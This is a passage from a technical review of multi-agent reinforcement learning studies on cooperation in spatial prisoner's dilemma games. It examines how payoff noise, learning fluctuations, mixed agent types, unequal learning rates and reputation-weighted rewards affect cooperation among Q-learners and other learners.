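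Bad luck therefore lasts much longer than good luck, and it mostly affects the action an agent uses most. In a population of defectors that action is defection, so noise raises cooperation at first. As cooperation spreads, cooperating exposes agents to the same bad luck, so the effect weakens, and it vanishes when agents use both actions equally.

The max term preserves this symmetry because the update rule treats cooperation and defection identically. Swapping the two labels throughout the table would change only the payoffs, which favour defection. The max term does push values upwards, because noise is more likely to have inflated the highest entry in a row. If both actions in a row are equally good and their values have independent Gaussian errors, the highest entry is too high by about 0.56 standard deviations on average.

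The pattern in the tables does not show what made the agents cooperate either. A self-regarding agent that cooperates persistently will occasionally defect while exploring, and it returns to cooperation only if, after defecting, it values cooperating more than defecting. Any population of persistent cooperators would therefore show the pattern that Wang, Jia and colleagues found. An agent that preferred to cooperate after defecting but to defect after cooperating would alternate, and its cooperation level would be about one half.

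Imitators can cooperate more often than they would by choosing at random because, even when noise hides the small advantage of defecting, they still see that neighbours in cooperative clusters earn more. An independent learner doesn't compare its payoffs with its neighbours', so nothing favours cooperation unless those neighbours respond to its choice.

Some features of the noise could still make learners more likely to cooperate. If the payoff from defecting varies more than the payoff from cooperating, lasting bad luck will affect defection more often, which biases learners in the same direction as in the island model. Skewed noise could also favour one action if it affects the two payoffs differently. If each player's disturbance were drawn once and kept for the whole run, some players would permanently earn more by cooperating. Their cooperation would then come from differences between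 agents, which averaging would not reduce.

In the weak game, cooperating and defecting yield the same payoff against a defector, so even slight noise determines which action an agent prefers among defectors. In the strong game, defecting yields more, so noise has to outweigh that difference to change the agent's preference. This makes the strong game the better test of noise's effect.

Another useful control would be stronger Gaussian noise. At α = 0.1 and γ = 0, Gaussian noise with 1.6 times the scale spreads the values about as widely as Lévy noise with m = 1.5. At γ = 0.9, matching that spread takes about 2.3 times the scale. If cooperation still rose only under Lévy noise, the rare jumps would be responsible, rather than the overall spread of the values.

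### Luck in the learning updates

Learning is noisy even when payoffs are exact, because an agent updates its values from whatever its partner happened to do, and a few exploratory moves in a row can mislead it. In *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, Barfuss and Meylahn (2023) tested whether this noise helps cooperation between two players who each saw both players' last moves. The players learned by Expected SARSA, a relative of Q-learning that replaces the highest value in the next state's row with the average of that row, weighted by the agent's own choice probabilities.

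Win-stay, lose-shift is the only one of the three rules such a pair can settle on that reliably supports cooperation. Barfuss and Meylahn first removed chance by updating every value with its exact average. At most 40 to 50% of pairs reached win-stay, lose-shift from 250 random starting tables, and this required learning and exploration rates below about 0.1.

They then reintroduced luck in controlled amounts. Agents kept their preferences fixed for a batch of K rounds, then updated their tables using the average of their experience. This is ordinary learning when K is 1, and the luck averages out completely as K approaches infinity. With batches of 2,048 or 4,096 rounds, α = 0.3, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the share of pairs in win-stay, lose-shift rose above 80%. This share kept rising during the run, while the shares in mutual defection and grim trigger rose at first and then fell.

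That 80% is a share of runs, not a cooperation level. At an exploration rate of 0.1, two agents following win-stay, lose-shift cooperate about 86% of the time. If the other 20% of pairs prefer to defect, the overall cooperation level is about 70%.

Barfuss and Meylahn repeated the test with several learning and exploration rates and with batches of 1,000 to 10,000 rounds. In many of these settings, nearly all pairs ended in win-stay, lose-shift, but batch size had no consistent effect. Longer batches are less noisy, so if noise causes the extra cooperation, lengthening them should eventually bring the share of cooperating pairs back towards its level without noise. The tests do not show that decline, so it is unclear how much noise pairs need to cooperate.

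### Which preferences survive the noise

Barfuss and Meylahn suspected that win-stay, lose-shift becomes more common because chance dislodges agents from it less easily than from mutual defection. Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, expressed this idea as a formula for ordinary Q-learning with constant exploration. Under these conditions, a pair of agents never settles permanently on one rule, so what matters is how much time it spends following each.

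A rule breaks down when noise reverses an agent's preference in one of the four rows. Meylahn and Schäfer assume that this happens in the row with the smallest gap between the values of cooperating and defecting. If so, the rule whose smallest gap is larger should last longer. In the strong game with very rare exploration, an agent that expects mutual defection values defecting above cooperating by b in every row. Under win-stay, lose-shift, the smallest gap is γ − b, the net loss from defecting once. This is larger than b if γ > 2b.

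With the strong game's payoffs, their general formula becomes

γ > 2b / [(1 − ε)(1 − ε(1 + b))].

This is exactly twice the discount factor at which win-stay, lose-shift becomes stable under the conditions from Geng and colleagues. At ε = 0.1 the minimum discount factors are:

| Temptation b | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win-stay, lose-shift is stable | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
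| It outlasts mutual defection | 0.25 | 0.51 | 0.77 | none is enough |

Noise therefore favours cooperation only in part of the range where cooperation is stable. At b = 0.3 and γ = 0.6, for example, a pair can learn win-stay, lose-shift, but fluctuations should move it from cooperation back to defection more often than from defection to cooperation.

Meylahn and Schäfer tested the formula on 13,680 combinations of payoffs and learning parameters, with ten starting tables for each combination and 200 million rounds per run. It predicted well whether cooperation or defection would dominate, scoring 0.85 to 0.95 on a measure where a perfect predictor scores 1 and one that always gives the same answer scores at most 0.5. These scores strongly support the formula, which uses only the gaps and leaves out how much the values fluctuate under each rule. Dolgopolov used a related method to derive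 the condition for memoryless learners.

The tests cover learning and exploration rates of 0.1 to 0.2 and discount factors up to 0.85. At lower rates, the behavior of many pairs still depended on their starting values after 200 million rounds. Meylahn and Schäfer suggest that Gaussian payoff noise would probably remove this dependence in the long run. If so, payoff noise would help pairs reach whichever rule is sturdier, even if that rule is mutual defection.

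### From a pair to a lattice

Noise in learning can select cooperation only if the agents have a cooperative rule that fluctuations don't easily destroy. The self-regarding learners in the Lévy study have no such rule, because defecting is always the better reply when the neighbours' tables stay fixed. Barfuss and Meylahn's results therefore cannot explain the effect of Lévy noise, even though both studies report that noise promotes cooperation. Ku and colleagues' agents cannot follow win-stay, lose-shift either.

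Agents with larger tables would still face the problem of weak influence. For cooperation to be as hard to dislodge as mutual defection, its return in the next round has to exceed its cost by at least b. The minimum discount factor calculated earlier for k neighbours with response strength r then doubles, as it does for a pair:

γ > 2kb / [(1 + b)r].

At b = 0.1 with four neighbours, this gives 0.73 if the neighbours respond fully. If they respond half as strongly, no discount factor is high enough. This estimate is rough because it counts only one round of responses and ignores differences in how much the values fluctuate. It still suggests that the same fluctuations that help a patient pair cooperate could push a lattice towards defection.

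The number of neighbours also affects how much payoff noise reaches an agent. If each game has its own disturbance and the agent averages its payoffs over four neighbours, the scale of Gaussian noise halves. Lévy noise with m = 1.5 keeps 63% of its scale, and Cauchy noise keeps all of it. Adding neighbours should therefore weaken any benefit of Gaussian noise much faster than that of Lévy noise. This difference does not arise if a program instead adds one disturbance to the agent's total payoff.

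Wang, Szalay and colleagues (2008) studied Q-learners on networks in an early paper, *Learning and Innovative Elements of Strategy Adoption Rules Expand Cooperative Network Topologies*. They reported that a low level of noise helped by making cooperation depend less on the shape of the network. But they added the noise to the rules agents used to adopt strategies, so the result does not show what noisy payoffs would do.

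Lattice runs may also be too short to show which outcome noise favours. Barfuss and Meylahn's pairs of agents took around a million rounds to reach high cooperation with ordinary updates, and around 100,000 with batch updates. Many lattice studies stop within that range. At low exploration rates, even a pair can take far longer to lose the influence of its starting values. To check for this influence, researchers could start one set of lattice runs with values that favour cooperation and another with values that favour defection. If the two sets still differ at the end, the reported cooperation level partly reflects the starting values.

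## Mixing different kinds of learner

In the models of payoff noise and learning luck, every agent follows the same rule. Another proposal is that variety among agents produces cooperation, so that a mixed population cooperates more than one made up of any single kind. Some support comes from experiments, cited by Sheng and colleagues, in which people used several modes of behaviour in proportions that changed over time.

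A mixture could raise cooperation in several largely unrelated ways. Some agents may follow a fixed rule that rewards neighbours for cooperating, which gives the learners a reason to cooperate. Some may copy whatever they see, so that a few learners can spread cooperation across the whole lattice. Differences between the learners may also preserve behaviour that a uniform population would lose. Only this last effect would show that variety among learners matters in itself.

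### Learners beside tit-for-tat players

Sheng and colleagues placed 10,000 agents on a 100 × 100 lattice, where they played the strong game with b = 0.1. Some were Q-learners with the ten-row table described earlier (α = 0.1, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.01). The others followed a version of tit-for-tat adapted to four neighbours, in which the player picks one neighbour at random each round and repeats that neighbour's previous action. In the basic version of the experiment, every agent kept its rule for the whole run.

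Q-learners alone reached a cooperation level of about 0.29, and tit-for-tat players alone stayed near 0.5, where they had started. An equal mixture of the two reached 0.86. When tit-for-tat players made up more than 80% of the population, but not all of it, almost every player cooperated. Sheng and colleagues call the Q-learners catalysts because a few of them were enough to produce this effect. The lattice with equal numbers of each showed no obvious clusters, which counts against network reciprocity as the explanation.

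The payoffs explain why learners cooperate beside tit-for-tat players. Agents add up their payoffs over four neighbours, so cooperating costs 4b = 0.4 in the current round. Each tit-for-tat neighbour has a one-in-four chance of copying that choice, and a neighbour's cooperation is worth 1 + b = 1.1. The expected return in the next round is therefore 0.9 × 1.1 / 4, or about 0.25 per tit-for-tat neighbour. The table compares this calculation with the preferences that Sheng and colleagues found when a quarter of the agents played tit-for-tat:

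| Tit-for-tat neighbours | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net gain from cooperating once | −0.40 | −0.15 | +0.10 | +0.34 | +0.59 |
| Learners' average preference | defect in all ten states | begin to cooperate | cooperate in all ten | cooperate in all ten | cooperate in all ten |

Although the calculation covers only one round of copying, it predicts the change at two tit-for-tat neighbours, close to where the learners changed. It also predicts that the number of such neighbours needed rises with the temptation b, to three above 0.13 and four above 0.20, and that even four are too few above 0.29. In the simulations, cooperation also fell gradually as b increased.

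The same threshold accounts for much of the effect of the mixing ratio. Suppose learners with at least two tit-for-tat neighbours always cooperate except when exploring, and the rest cooperate at the 0.29 of a pure learning population:

| Share of tit-for-tat players | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learners with at least two beside them | 26% | 69% | 95% | 99.6% |
| Predicted cooperation among learners | 47% | 77% | 96% | 99% |

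These predictions are somewhat lower than the simulated level for the whole half-and-half population, which was 0.86. Learners with one tit-for-tat neighbour probably account for part of the difference.

One of the reported preferences looks inconsistent with the others. In the half-and-half mixture, learners preferred defection by more than 15 points of value when all four neighbours had just defected. Yet most of them had at least two tit-for-tat neighbours, and in the other mixture learners with that many cooperated in every state. The learners may have had too little experience of this state to value their actions accurately. With 86% of agents cooperating, an agent would see four defectors in about 0.04% of rounds if its neighbours chose independently, and it would try its less-preferred action there less than once in 500,000 rounds. The starting values lay between 0 and 1, while full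 cooperation is worth 40 in the long run, so a few early losses from cooperating among defectors could leave the value of cooperating in that state far too low for the rest of the run.

### A few learners can tip the lattice

Tit-for-tat players of this kind have no preference for either action. Their rule is the voter model from statistical physics, in which each individual repeatedly adopts the opinion of a random neighbour. Mobilia notes in *Does a single zealot affect an infinite group of voters?* that the voter model conserves the average opinion. The pure tit-for-tat population therefore averaged 0.5 only because it started evenly split between the two actions. If it had started at 0.2, the average would have stayed at 0.2.

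Adding learners removes this dependence on the start. Let ω be the share of tit-for-tat players, t their cooperation level and q the level among learners. Ignoring spatial detail, a tit-for-tat player copies one of its own kind with probability ω and a learner otherwise, so the levels settle when

t = ωt + (1 − ω)q.

This gives t = q for any ω below 1. Tit-for-tat players end up doing what the learners do, even if there are very few learners. On the lattice, tit-for-tat players cooperate slightly more than the learners, presumably because the learners they copy all have tit-for-tat neighbours.

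Mobilia worked out the extreme case, a single individual that always favours the same opinion. In two dimensions, this individual eventually converts an infinite population to its opinion, but the remaining disagreement shrinks only as one over the logarithm of time. A finite lattice of 10,000 agents reaches consensus much sooner, probably after tens of thousands of rounds. The voter model therefore predicts full cooperation in an almost pure tit-for-tat population if the few learners cooperate persistently, and agents that always cooperated without learning would have the same effect.

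Whether a slight bias toward cooperation can explain the result depends on the kind of bias. *On the Role of Zealotry in the Voter Model* (2007) gives the average outcome when each side has some fixed individuals, who never change their position. Applied to cooperation, the average level is the number of fixed cooperators divided by the number of all fixed individuals. If 60% of the fixed individuals cooperate, average cooperation is 60%. A small majority of cooperating learners would therefore produce only a small majority of cooperators in the population.

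A slight bias in the learners' *values* has a much larger effect. Except when exploring, an epsilon-greedy learner takes the higher-valued action, however small the difference. The net gain of 0.10 with two tit-for-tat neighbours is enough to make a learner cooperate almost always, and the tit-for-tat players then spread its behaviour. Their responses also give the learner its reason to cooperate, which a tie-breaker would not.

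One detail of the pure tit-for-tat run doesn't fit the voter model. Chance should remove large clusters from a lattice of this size within roughly 100,000 rounds, but Sheng and colleagues still show large clusters and a level of 0.51 after two million rounds. Their program may give these players some randomness that the description leaves out.

### Agents that switch between rules

Sheng and colleagues also ran a version in which agents had no fixed type. In every round, each agent played tit-for-tat with probability ω and otherwise followed its Q-table, which it updated in both cases. Cooperation was higher than with fixed types and came close to 100% even at ω = 0.25. Since all the agents in this version followed the same blended rule, the result suggests that differences between agents were not what raised cooperation.

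Sheng and colleagues attribute the improvement to the lack of lasting pairs of learners. When types are fixed, two neighbouring learners can defect against each other indefinitely, but switching types keeps breaking up such pairs. Switching also gives every agent four neighbours that sometimes copy it, whereas with fixed types that number depends on the agent's position.

Copying alone does not seem to be enough to make cooperation worthwhile at ω = 0.25, because an agent that cooperates gives up 0.4 in payoff and gets back only about 0.25 from its four neighbours together. But the agents also learned to prefer cooperation when at least two neighbours had just cooperated, and defection otherwise. If one agent's cooperation made each neighbour about five percentage points more likely to cooperate when following its Q-table, the extra return would make up the difference. Copying may therefore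 help by returning enough of the lost payoff that a small learned response can make up the rest. This would be a benefit of combining two rules, but it does not require the agents to differ from one another.

In long runs, Sheng and colleagues saw cooperation repeatedly fall from its high level and recover. Learners that tried defecting among cooperators earned more for a while, and their neighbours began to defect too. Payoffs then fell, partly because of the tit-for-tat responses, and the learners went back to cooperating.

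In a further version, agents switched rules whenever they earned less than in the previous round. The population spent about half its time using each rule and reached nearly full cooperation after about 10,000 rounds, though cooperation again fluctuated later. Agents did not need to know a good mixing ratio in advance, but almost any ratio works in this model.

### Neighbours with a threshold

The choice of ratio matters more when the fixed agents have stricter conditions for cooperating. In *Evolution of cooperation in a bimodal mixture of conditional cooperators*, Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2025) mixed Q-learners with agents they call hard conditional cooperators, which cooperate only if at least a set number of their neighbours have just cooperated. An agent with a threshold of 0 always cooperates, and one with a threshold of 4 cooperates only when all four neighbours did.

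The game, lattice size and learning parameters matched those of Sheng and colleagues, but Q-learners alone reached 0.47 instead of 0.29. These Q-learners based their choices on the number of cooperators among themselves and their neighbours, which gives six rows in the Q-table instead of ten, and they averaged their payoffs instead of adding them. Such details can evidently affect the result as much as some of the mixtures do, so each mixture has to be judged against its own baseline.

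When cooperation and defection start out evenly split, a population made up only of hard conditional cooperators ends up all cooperating at thresholds of 0, 1 or 2 and all defecting at 3 or 4. Adding more of these agents to a learning population steadily raised cooperation at thresholds of 0, 1 and 2 and lowered it at 4. At a threshold of 3, cooperation peaked when they made up about 30% of the population. The mixture was then more cooperative than the learners alone, even though the conditional cooperators would all defect on their own.

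At thresholds of 0 and 1, the learners cooperated less than in a population of their own kind, and less still as the number of fixed agents grew. Overall cooperation rose only because the fixed agents were themselves cooperating. For example, if half the population always cooperates and the learners stay at 0.47, the overall level is about 0.74.

Whether fixed agents reward cooperation depends on how often a single neighbour's choice changes what they do. An agent with a threshold of 3 reacts to one neighbour's choice only if exactly two of its other three neighbours cooperate. If neighbours choose independently, the chance of being decisive is:

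| Threshold | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47% of agents cooperate | 0% | 15% | 40% | 35% | 10% |
| 75% of agents cooperate | 0% | 2% | 14% | 42% | 42% |
| 90% of agents cooperate | 0% | 0.1% | 3% | 24% | 73% |

At b = 0.1, cooperation brings a learner more reward than defection within one round only if these chances add up to more than 40% over all its threshold neighbours. An agent that always cooperates adds nothing to this total, and one with a threshold of 1 adds very little once cooperation is common, so learners exploit both. At a threshold of 2, the reward for cooperating is strong at first and fades as cooperation spreads. Zhao and colleagues found a matching pattern. Their learners became more cooperative as the first fixed agents were added, and less cooperative once the fixed agents exceeded about 40%. At a threshold of 3, the reward remains substantial as cooperation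 spreads. A threshold of 4 would reward cooperation well in a very cooperative population, but would do little to help a population become that cooperative.

Above the peak at a threshold of 3, too many demanding agents end up next to each other and defect together, whatever the learners do. The advantage disappeared once b reached about 0.18.

When agents switched between the two rules at random, the decline became abrupt. At a threshold of 3, cooperation dropped from 0.75 to 0.25 when agents used the fixed rule about 33% of the time, and to zero at about 41%. Near these points, runs with identical settings could end at either level. Clusters mattered, unlike in the tit-for-tat mixtures. Where a few neighbouring agents happened to meet the threshold, they kept each other cooperating, and the patch grew until it covered the lattice. The drops occurred at the same percentages on lattices of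 up to 300 × 300 sites, so they are not an effect of small populations.

Other changes weakened the result. Zhao and colleagues replaced the sharp threshold with a smooth one, so that an agent's chance of cooperating rose gradually with the number of cooperating neighbours. The peak at a threshold of 3 then disappeared for agents with fixed rules. They also let agents switch rules after a fall in payoff, as Sheng and colleagues had done. Agents then used the fixed rule 50 to 60% of the time, well above the useful range, and cooperation vanished at thresholds of 3 and 4. Agents that follow their own payoffs therefore may not reach a mixture that would help the whole population.

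### Learners among imitators

Geng, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement learning explains various conditional cooperation*, mixed Q-learners with agents that copy neighbours by the Fermi rule, also on a square lattice. The mixture cooperated more than pure imitators did. This is easy to achieve in the strong game, where pure imitators stop cooperating entirely at very low temptation. Adding almost any learner would raise cooperation, if only through exploration. Geng, Liu and colleagues do not claim in their abstract that the mixture cooperated more than pure Q-learners, which would be a more demanding comparison.

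The mixture changed how an agent's cooperation depended on its neighbours. With a moderate share of learners, agents showed conditional cooperation and "moody" conditional cooperation, in which the response to neighbours also depends on the agent's own last action. Both pure populations showed a hump-shaped pattern, in which cooperation rises as more neighbours cooperate, then falls when nearly all of them do. People show all of these patterns in experiments, but a similar response curve is only indirect evidence for a mixture of learning rules, since Zhao and colleagues attribute hump-shaped behaviour to Q-learners that exploit very cooperative surroundings.

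Imitators can reward a learner's cooperation in much the same way as tit-for-tat players. In the limit of very noisy imitation, an agent picks a random neighbour and copies it half the time, regardless of payoffs. It copies a given learner in one round out of eight, half as often as a tit-for-tat player would, but then keeps the copied action for two rounds on average. With b = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the learner's expected return is about 0.23 per imitating neighbour, compared with 0.25 per tit-for-tat neighbour. More accurate imitation weakens this incentive in one respect, because a learner that cooperates earns less and is therefore less likely to be copied.

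Learners may not always help imitators cooperate. At very low temptation, imitators can reach full cooperation on their own, so adding learners that sometimes defect could only reduce cooperation. Learners should help at temptations where clusters of imitators fail to sustain cooperation.

In 2022, Han, Zhao and Xia combined imitation with Bush-Mosteller learning and called the result hybrid learning. According to Sheng and colleagues, this raised cooperation within some parameter ranges. The earlier evidence on clusters makes the combination plausible, but because the gain was limited to those ranges, combining two kinds of learning is not enough by itself to raise cooperation.

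Mixing learning rules can also raise cooperation without reinforcement learning. Sheng and colleagues cite a study in which a mixture of Fermi imitators and tit-for-tat players cooperated much more, whether each agent kept one rule or switched. Mixing payoff-based imitation with conformity has also raised cooperation, while mixing imitation with innovation has lowered it. AIP's *Mixed update rules point to the dynamics of cooperation in simulated populations* describes a recent model that combines imitation with conformity.

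### Replacing one part of a mixture

Mixtures of rules are easier to interpret when researchers replace one kind of agent at a time. In the tit-for-tat model, replacing the learners with agents that always cooperate would show how much of the result comes from passing on behaviour. The voter model already predicts full cooperation in that case, but including the learners also explains why any agent starts to cooperate persistently.

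Replacing the tit-for-tat players with agents that replay actions recorded in an earlier run would test whether the players' responses matter. The learners would see just as many cooperators but could no longer influence them. If the learners' cooperation then fell back to about 0.29, the responses were sustaining it. The same test with hard conditional cooperators would separate the reward they provide from the cooperation they contribute themselves.

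A third replacement gives every agent the same blend of rules, as random switching does. In both lattice models, some blended populations cooperated more than populations with fixed types in the same proportions. These models therefore provide much stronger evidence that responsive neighbours increase cooperation than that variety among agents does.

Differences can also arise among agents that start out identical. The copying and persistent agents on Mangold and colleagues' diluted lattices shared a learning rule and differed only in what they had learned to do. A test that prevented such differences from developing would be harder to design, since they are part of the learning.

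### Unequal learning rates

A clearer case for variety comes from agents that differ only in how fast they learn. In *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, Wolfe and Plotkin (2026) studied 2,500 agents playing a repeated donation game in which a cooperator gives up half of what the other player gains. Each agent cooperates with probability p (its *reciprocity*) after the other player cooperated, and with probability q (its *forgiveness*) after the other player defected. The tit-for-tat strategy has p near 1 and q near 0.

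These agents learn by gradient ascent rather than Q-learning. Each one computes how small changes in p and q would alter its long-run average payoff against the whole population, then adjusts both in the direction of steepest gain. The learning rate sets the step size. In one treatment every agent had a rate of 0.2, and in the other the rates were spread evenly between 0.01 and 0.39, also averaging 0.2.

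With equal rates, the population ended up always defecting. With unequal rates, it approached generous tit-for-tat, which always cooperates in response to cooperation and forgives about half of all defections. Payoffs were then close to the best the population could achieve.

The outcome depends on how strongly agents respond to one another. If an agent cooperates more often, its partner's long-run cooperation rises by p − q times as much, using the partner's values. More cooperation therefore pays against a given partner only if

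p − q > cost / benefit,

which is 0.5 here. The agents start with random values of p and q, so only one in eight is responsive enough. Against such a population, every agent gains by lowering both probabilities, and fast learners soon become defectors.

Slow learners have barely changed by the time the fast ones defect, so they do most of their learning among defectors. There, an agent almost never sees cooperation, so its response to cooperation hardly affects its payoff, while its forgiveness lowers its payoff in nearly every round. In a population made up entirely of defectors, an agent's forgiveness falls 999 times as fast as its reciprocity. Slow learners that began with high reciprocity therefore lose mainly their forgiveness and end up close to tit-for-tat. When all agents learn at the same rate, they go through the early, damaging part of the decline together and keep less reciprocity.

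Once forgiveness has collapsed everywhere, the outcome depends on how many reciprocators remain. They gain most from meeting each other, because each one's cooperation sustains the other's. If enough remain, the average agent gains by becoming more reciprocal, and forgiveness later recovers. Wolfe and Plotkin confirmed this by changing the rates at the turning point. A population that started with unequal rates still reached generous tit-for-tat after they gave all agents the same sufficiently low rate, while one that started with equal rates still ended in defection after they made the rates unequal. Unequal rates mattered during the decline, when they kept high reciprocity from disappearing.

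Slow learners protect reciprocity because they learn more slowly than the other agents, so a low average learning rate would probably not have the same effect. When all agents take small steps at the same rate, lowering that rate slows learning without changing its path.

After random disturbances to generous tit-for-tat, populations with unequal rates returned to high reciprocity in all 500 simulations, while those with equal rates never did. A wider spread of rates let cooperation survive at lower benefit-to-cost ratios, although at some ratios no spread was enough. The outcome often depended on chance with 10 agents, but with 1,000 it was nearly certain, whether cooperation survived or not.

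Noise can substitute for variety among the learners. When Wolfe and Plotkin added small random disturbances to the updates, a population with equal rates also approached generous tit-for-tat, while an isolated pair still ended in defection. Barfuss and Meylahn's noisy pairs did reach cooperation, but they could learn win-stay, lose-shift. That strategy depends on an agent's own last move, which Wolfe and Plotkin's strategies ignore.

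Every agent plays every other one, so the population has no spatial structure. It is uncertain how much of the result would carry over to Q-learners on a lattice. The agents here respond to each partner separately, whereas a lattice agent makes one choice for all four neighbours, which weakens its response to any one of them. Epsilon-greedy learners also cannot adopt generous tit-for-tat, because they nearly always take the higher-valued action in a given state and so cannot forgive half of all defections. The way reciprocity survives does have a counterpart in Q-learning, where an agent surrounded by defectors rarely updates the Q-table rows for cooperative neighbourhoods.

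Unequal learning rates can also be harmful in a spatial setting. In *Spatial Pattern Formation from Multi-Agent Learning in Public Goods Dilemmas*, 448 fixed cooperators and 192 fixed defectors used Q-learning to learn how to move around a ring of 64 patches. Random movement gave a total welfare of 2,199. When both types learned at a rate of 0.05, welfare fell to 1,977, and when the defectors' rate was cut to a quarter of that, it fell to 1,599. The cooperators crowded together around the resource they produced, and the harm from crowding outweighed the benefit. Because the agents' types never changed, these results show effects on welfare, not on the level of cooperation. Learning rates also differed only between types, not within them.

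A lattice version of Wolfe and Plotkin's comparison would give Q-learners different values of α and compare them with a uniform population with the same average α. Cooperation among Q-learners already depends on α, so the experiment would need a further control. Slow learners might cooperate more and fast ones less, just as they would among their own kind. To show that learning alongside agents of another speed increases cooperation, the mixture's cooperation rate would have to exceed the average rate of separate populations, one for each α, weighted by their shares of the mixture.

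## Adding reputation, neighbours' payoffs or punishment

Most of the learners described so far learned only from the game's payoffs. Other models add a social element, such as a reputation that rises with cooperation, a share in the neighbours' earnings, or a fine for defecting. Some of these models reach nearly full cooperation on the lattice. But many of the additions change the reward that a Q-learner tries to increase. If they make cooperation the more rewarding action, the agents no longer face a prisoner's dilemma, so their cooperation is not surprising.

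Social signals can change an agent's information or its reward. An agent that counts its cooperating neighbours has more information than one that observes only itself, but its reward is still the game payoff. Rewarding an agent for a good reputation gives it an incentive that the game does not provide.

*Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) counts a dilemma as resolved when every agent prefers to cooperate. A simple version of this test compares an agent's reward from always cooperating with its reward from always defecting, while its neighbours' behaviour is held fixed. With game payoffs alone, always cooperating never brings more reward.

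### Reputation as part of the reward

The most detailed of the reputation models comes from *Reinforcement learning with reputation-based adaptive exploration promotes cooperation*, in which Li, Zhu and colleagues put 40,000 self-regarding Q-learners on a 200 × 200 lattice to play the weak game. The agents act one at a time, with α and γ both set to 0.8. Each has a reputation between 0 and 100, which starts at 50 and changes whenever the agent acts:

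| | Reputation below 50 | Reputation of 50 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | +δ | +1 |
| Agent defects | −1 | −δ |

When δ is above 1, agents with a poor reputation recover quickly by cooperating, and those with a good one lose a lot by defecting. Li and colleagues base this on psychological evidence that people hold high-status individuals to stricter standards.

Reputation enters the reward with a weight θ:

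reward = (1 − θ) × game payoff + θ × 4b × reputation / 100.

The factor 4b is the most an agent can earn from the game in one turn, so it puts both parts on the same scale. Reputation also sets how much each agent explores:

ε = ε₀^(1 + tanh[η × (own reputation − neighbours' average) / 100]).

With a baseline exploration rate ε₀ of 0.02 and η = 1, an agent with a reputation of 0 explores in 39% of its turns when its neighbours have 100. An agent with a reputation of 100 explores in 0.1% of its turns when its neighbours have 0. A negative η reverses the pattern, and at η = 0 every agent explores at the baseline rate.

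Cooperation rose with θ, δ and η, and raising δ and η together had more effect than raising either alone. These trends held across four reputation ranges and four thresholds between low and high reputation. At b = 1.5, with δ = 3 and η = 1, most agents defected when θ was 0.1, and nearly all cooperated when it was 0.9. At θ = 0.6, the lattice settled into a chessboard pattern of high-reputation cooperators alternating with low-reputation defectors.

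To see what the reward favours, suppose an agent's neighbours never change and n of them cooperate. If the agent always cooperates, its reputation climbs to 100 and it receives (1 − θ)n + 4bθ per turn. If it always defects, its reputation falls to 0 and it receives (1 − θ)bn. Cooperating is better when

4bθ > (1 − θ)(b − 1)n.

The condition is hardest to meet when all four neighbours cooperate. At b = 1.4, θ must then exceed about 0.22, and above that value the reward favours cooperation whatever the neighbours do. A θ of one third is enough for any temptation below 2, and Li and colleagues ran most of their experiments at 0.6.

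Half the lattice still preferred defection at θ = 0.6, probably because reputation builds slowly and these agents discount the future heavily. With δ = 3, a defector with no reputation needs 66 turns of cooperation to reach 100. At γ = 0.8, a reward ten turns away counts for only 11% of its value. After discounting, the switch to cooperation brings the defector only about 15% of the full reputation bonus. The table gives the value θ must exceed for cooperation to pay when all four neighbours cooperate:

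| Temptation b | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once reputations have settled | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| For a defector starting with no reputation | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.75 |

At b = 1.5, a θ of 0.6 lies between the two thresholds, and a θ of 0.9 lies above both. At 0.6, a defector among cooperators would eventually do better by cooperating, but it discounts future payoffs too heavily to switch. The second row assumes that agents know how reputation works. Q-learners can only approximate this knowledge, but the row still fits the patterns on the lattice.

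Li and colleagues explain the chessboard pattern by looking at a single turn. One choice changes the agent's reputation by δ + 1, or 4 points. At θ = 0.6 and b = 1.5, this outweighs the extra payoff from defecting only when fewer than 0.72 neighbours cooperate, meaning when none do. An agent therefore does better by cooperating if all its neighbours defect and by defecting if any of them cooperate, so neighbouring agents settle into opposite roles. On average, 87% of the neighbours of high-reputation cooperators were low-reputation defectors, and 96% of the neighbours of those defectors were high-reputation cooperators. Agents mostly kept their roles instead of taking turns.

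Cooperation in this state stayed near 60% over a wide range of temptations, although a perfect chessboard would give 50%. Exploration accounts for nearly all the difference. The low-reputation defectors explore in up to 39% of their turns and cooperate in half of those, so they cooperate in up to about 20% of their turns. If the other half of the lattice almost always cooperates, the average is 60%. Li and colleagues also credit the quick recovery of reputation under a high δ, but exploration leaves little of the difference for that recovery to explain. The exploration rates do not depend on the temptation b, which would also explain why the level of cooperation hardly changes with it.

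Exploration also makes another result harder to interpret. Li and colleagues recorded when a defector switched to cooperation and then cooperated at least twice more. With both reputation mechanisms active, many of these switches occurred among agents with three or four cooperating neighbours, where defecting is most tempting. They take this as a sign that cooperation had become stable under temptation. In a chessboard pattern, however, the agents with four cooperating neighbours are the defectors. If they cooperate at random in 20% of their turns, such a run will begin about once in 160 turns, even if they have not learned to cooperate.

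*Shaping the learning signal in a combined Q-learning rule*, by Du, Li and colleagues, uses a simpler design. Reputation rises or falls by one point per round, exploration is fixed, and the reward is a weighted average of reputation and game payoff, both scaled to between 0 and 1. The weight on reputation, β, plays the same role as θ, and the reward favours cooperation under the same condition. The temptations are much lower, so a very small β is enough. At b = 1.02, used for the maps of learning parameters, β must exceed 0.02. At b = 1.05, used for the pictures of the lattice, the threshold is 0.045. The pictures with reputation in the reward use β between 0.3 and 1, and at β = 1 the game payoff does not count.

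Du and colleagues describe this as changing the learning signal but not the game. The payoff matrix does stay the same, but an agent learns only from its reward, so changing the reward changes the game for the agent. Their more useful finding may be that agents can fail to learn cooperation even when the reward favours it. With a learning rate near zero, reputation had no effect because the agents' value estimates hardly changed. Cooperation also stayed low when the discount factor approached 1.

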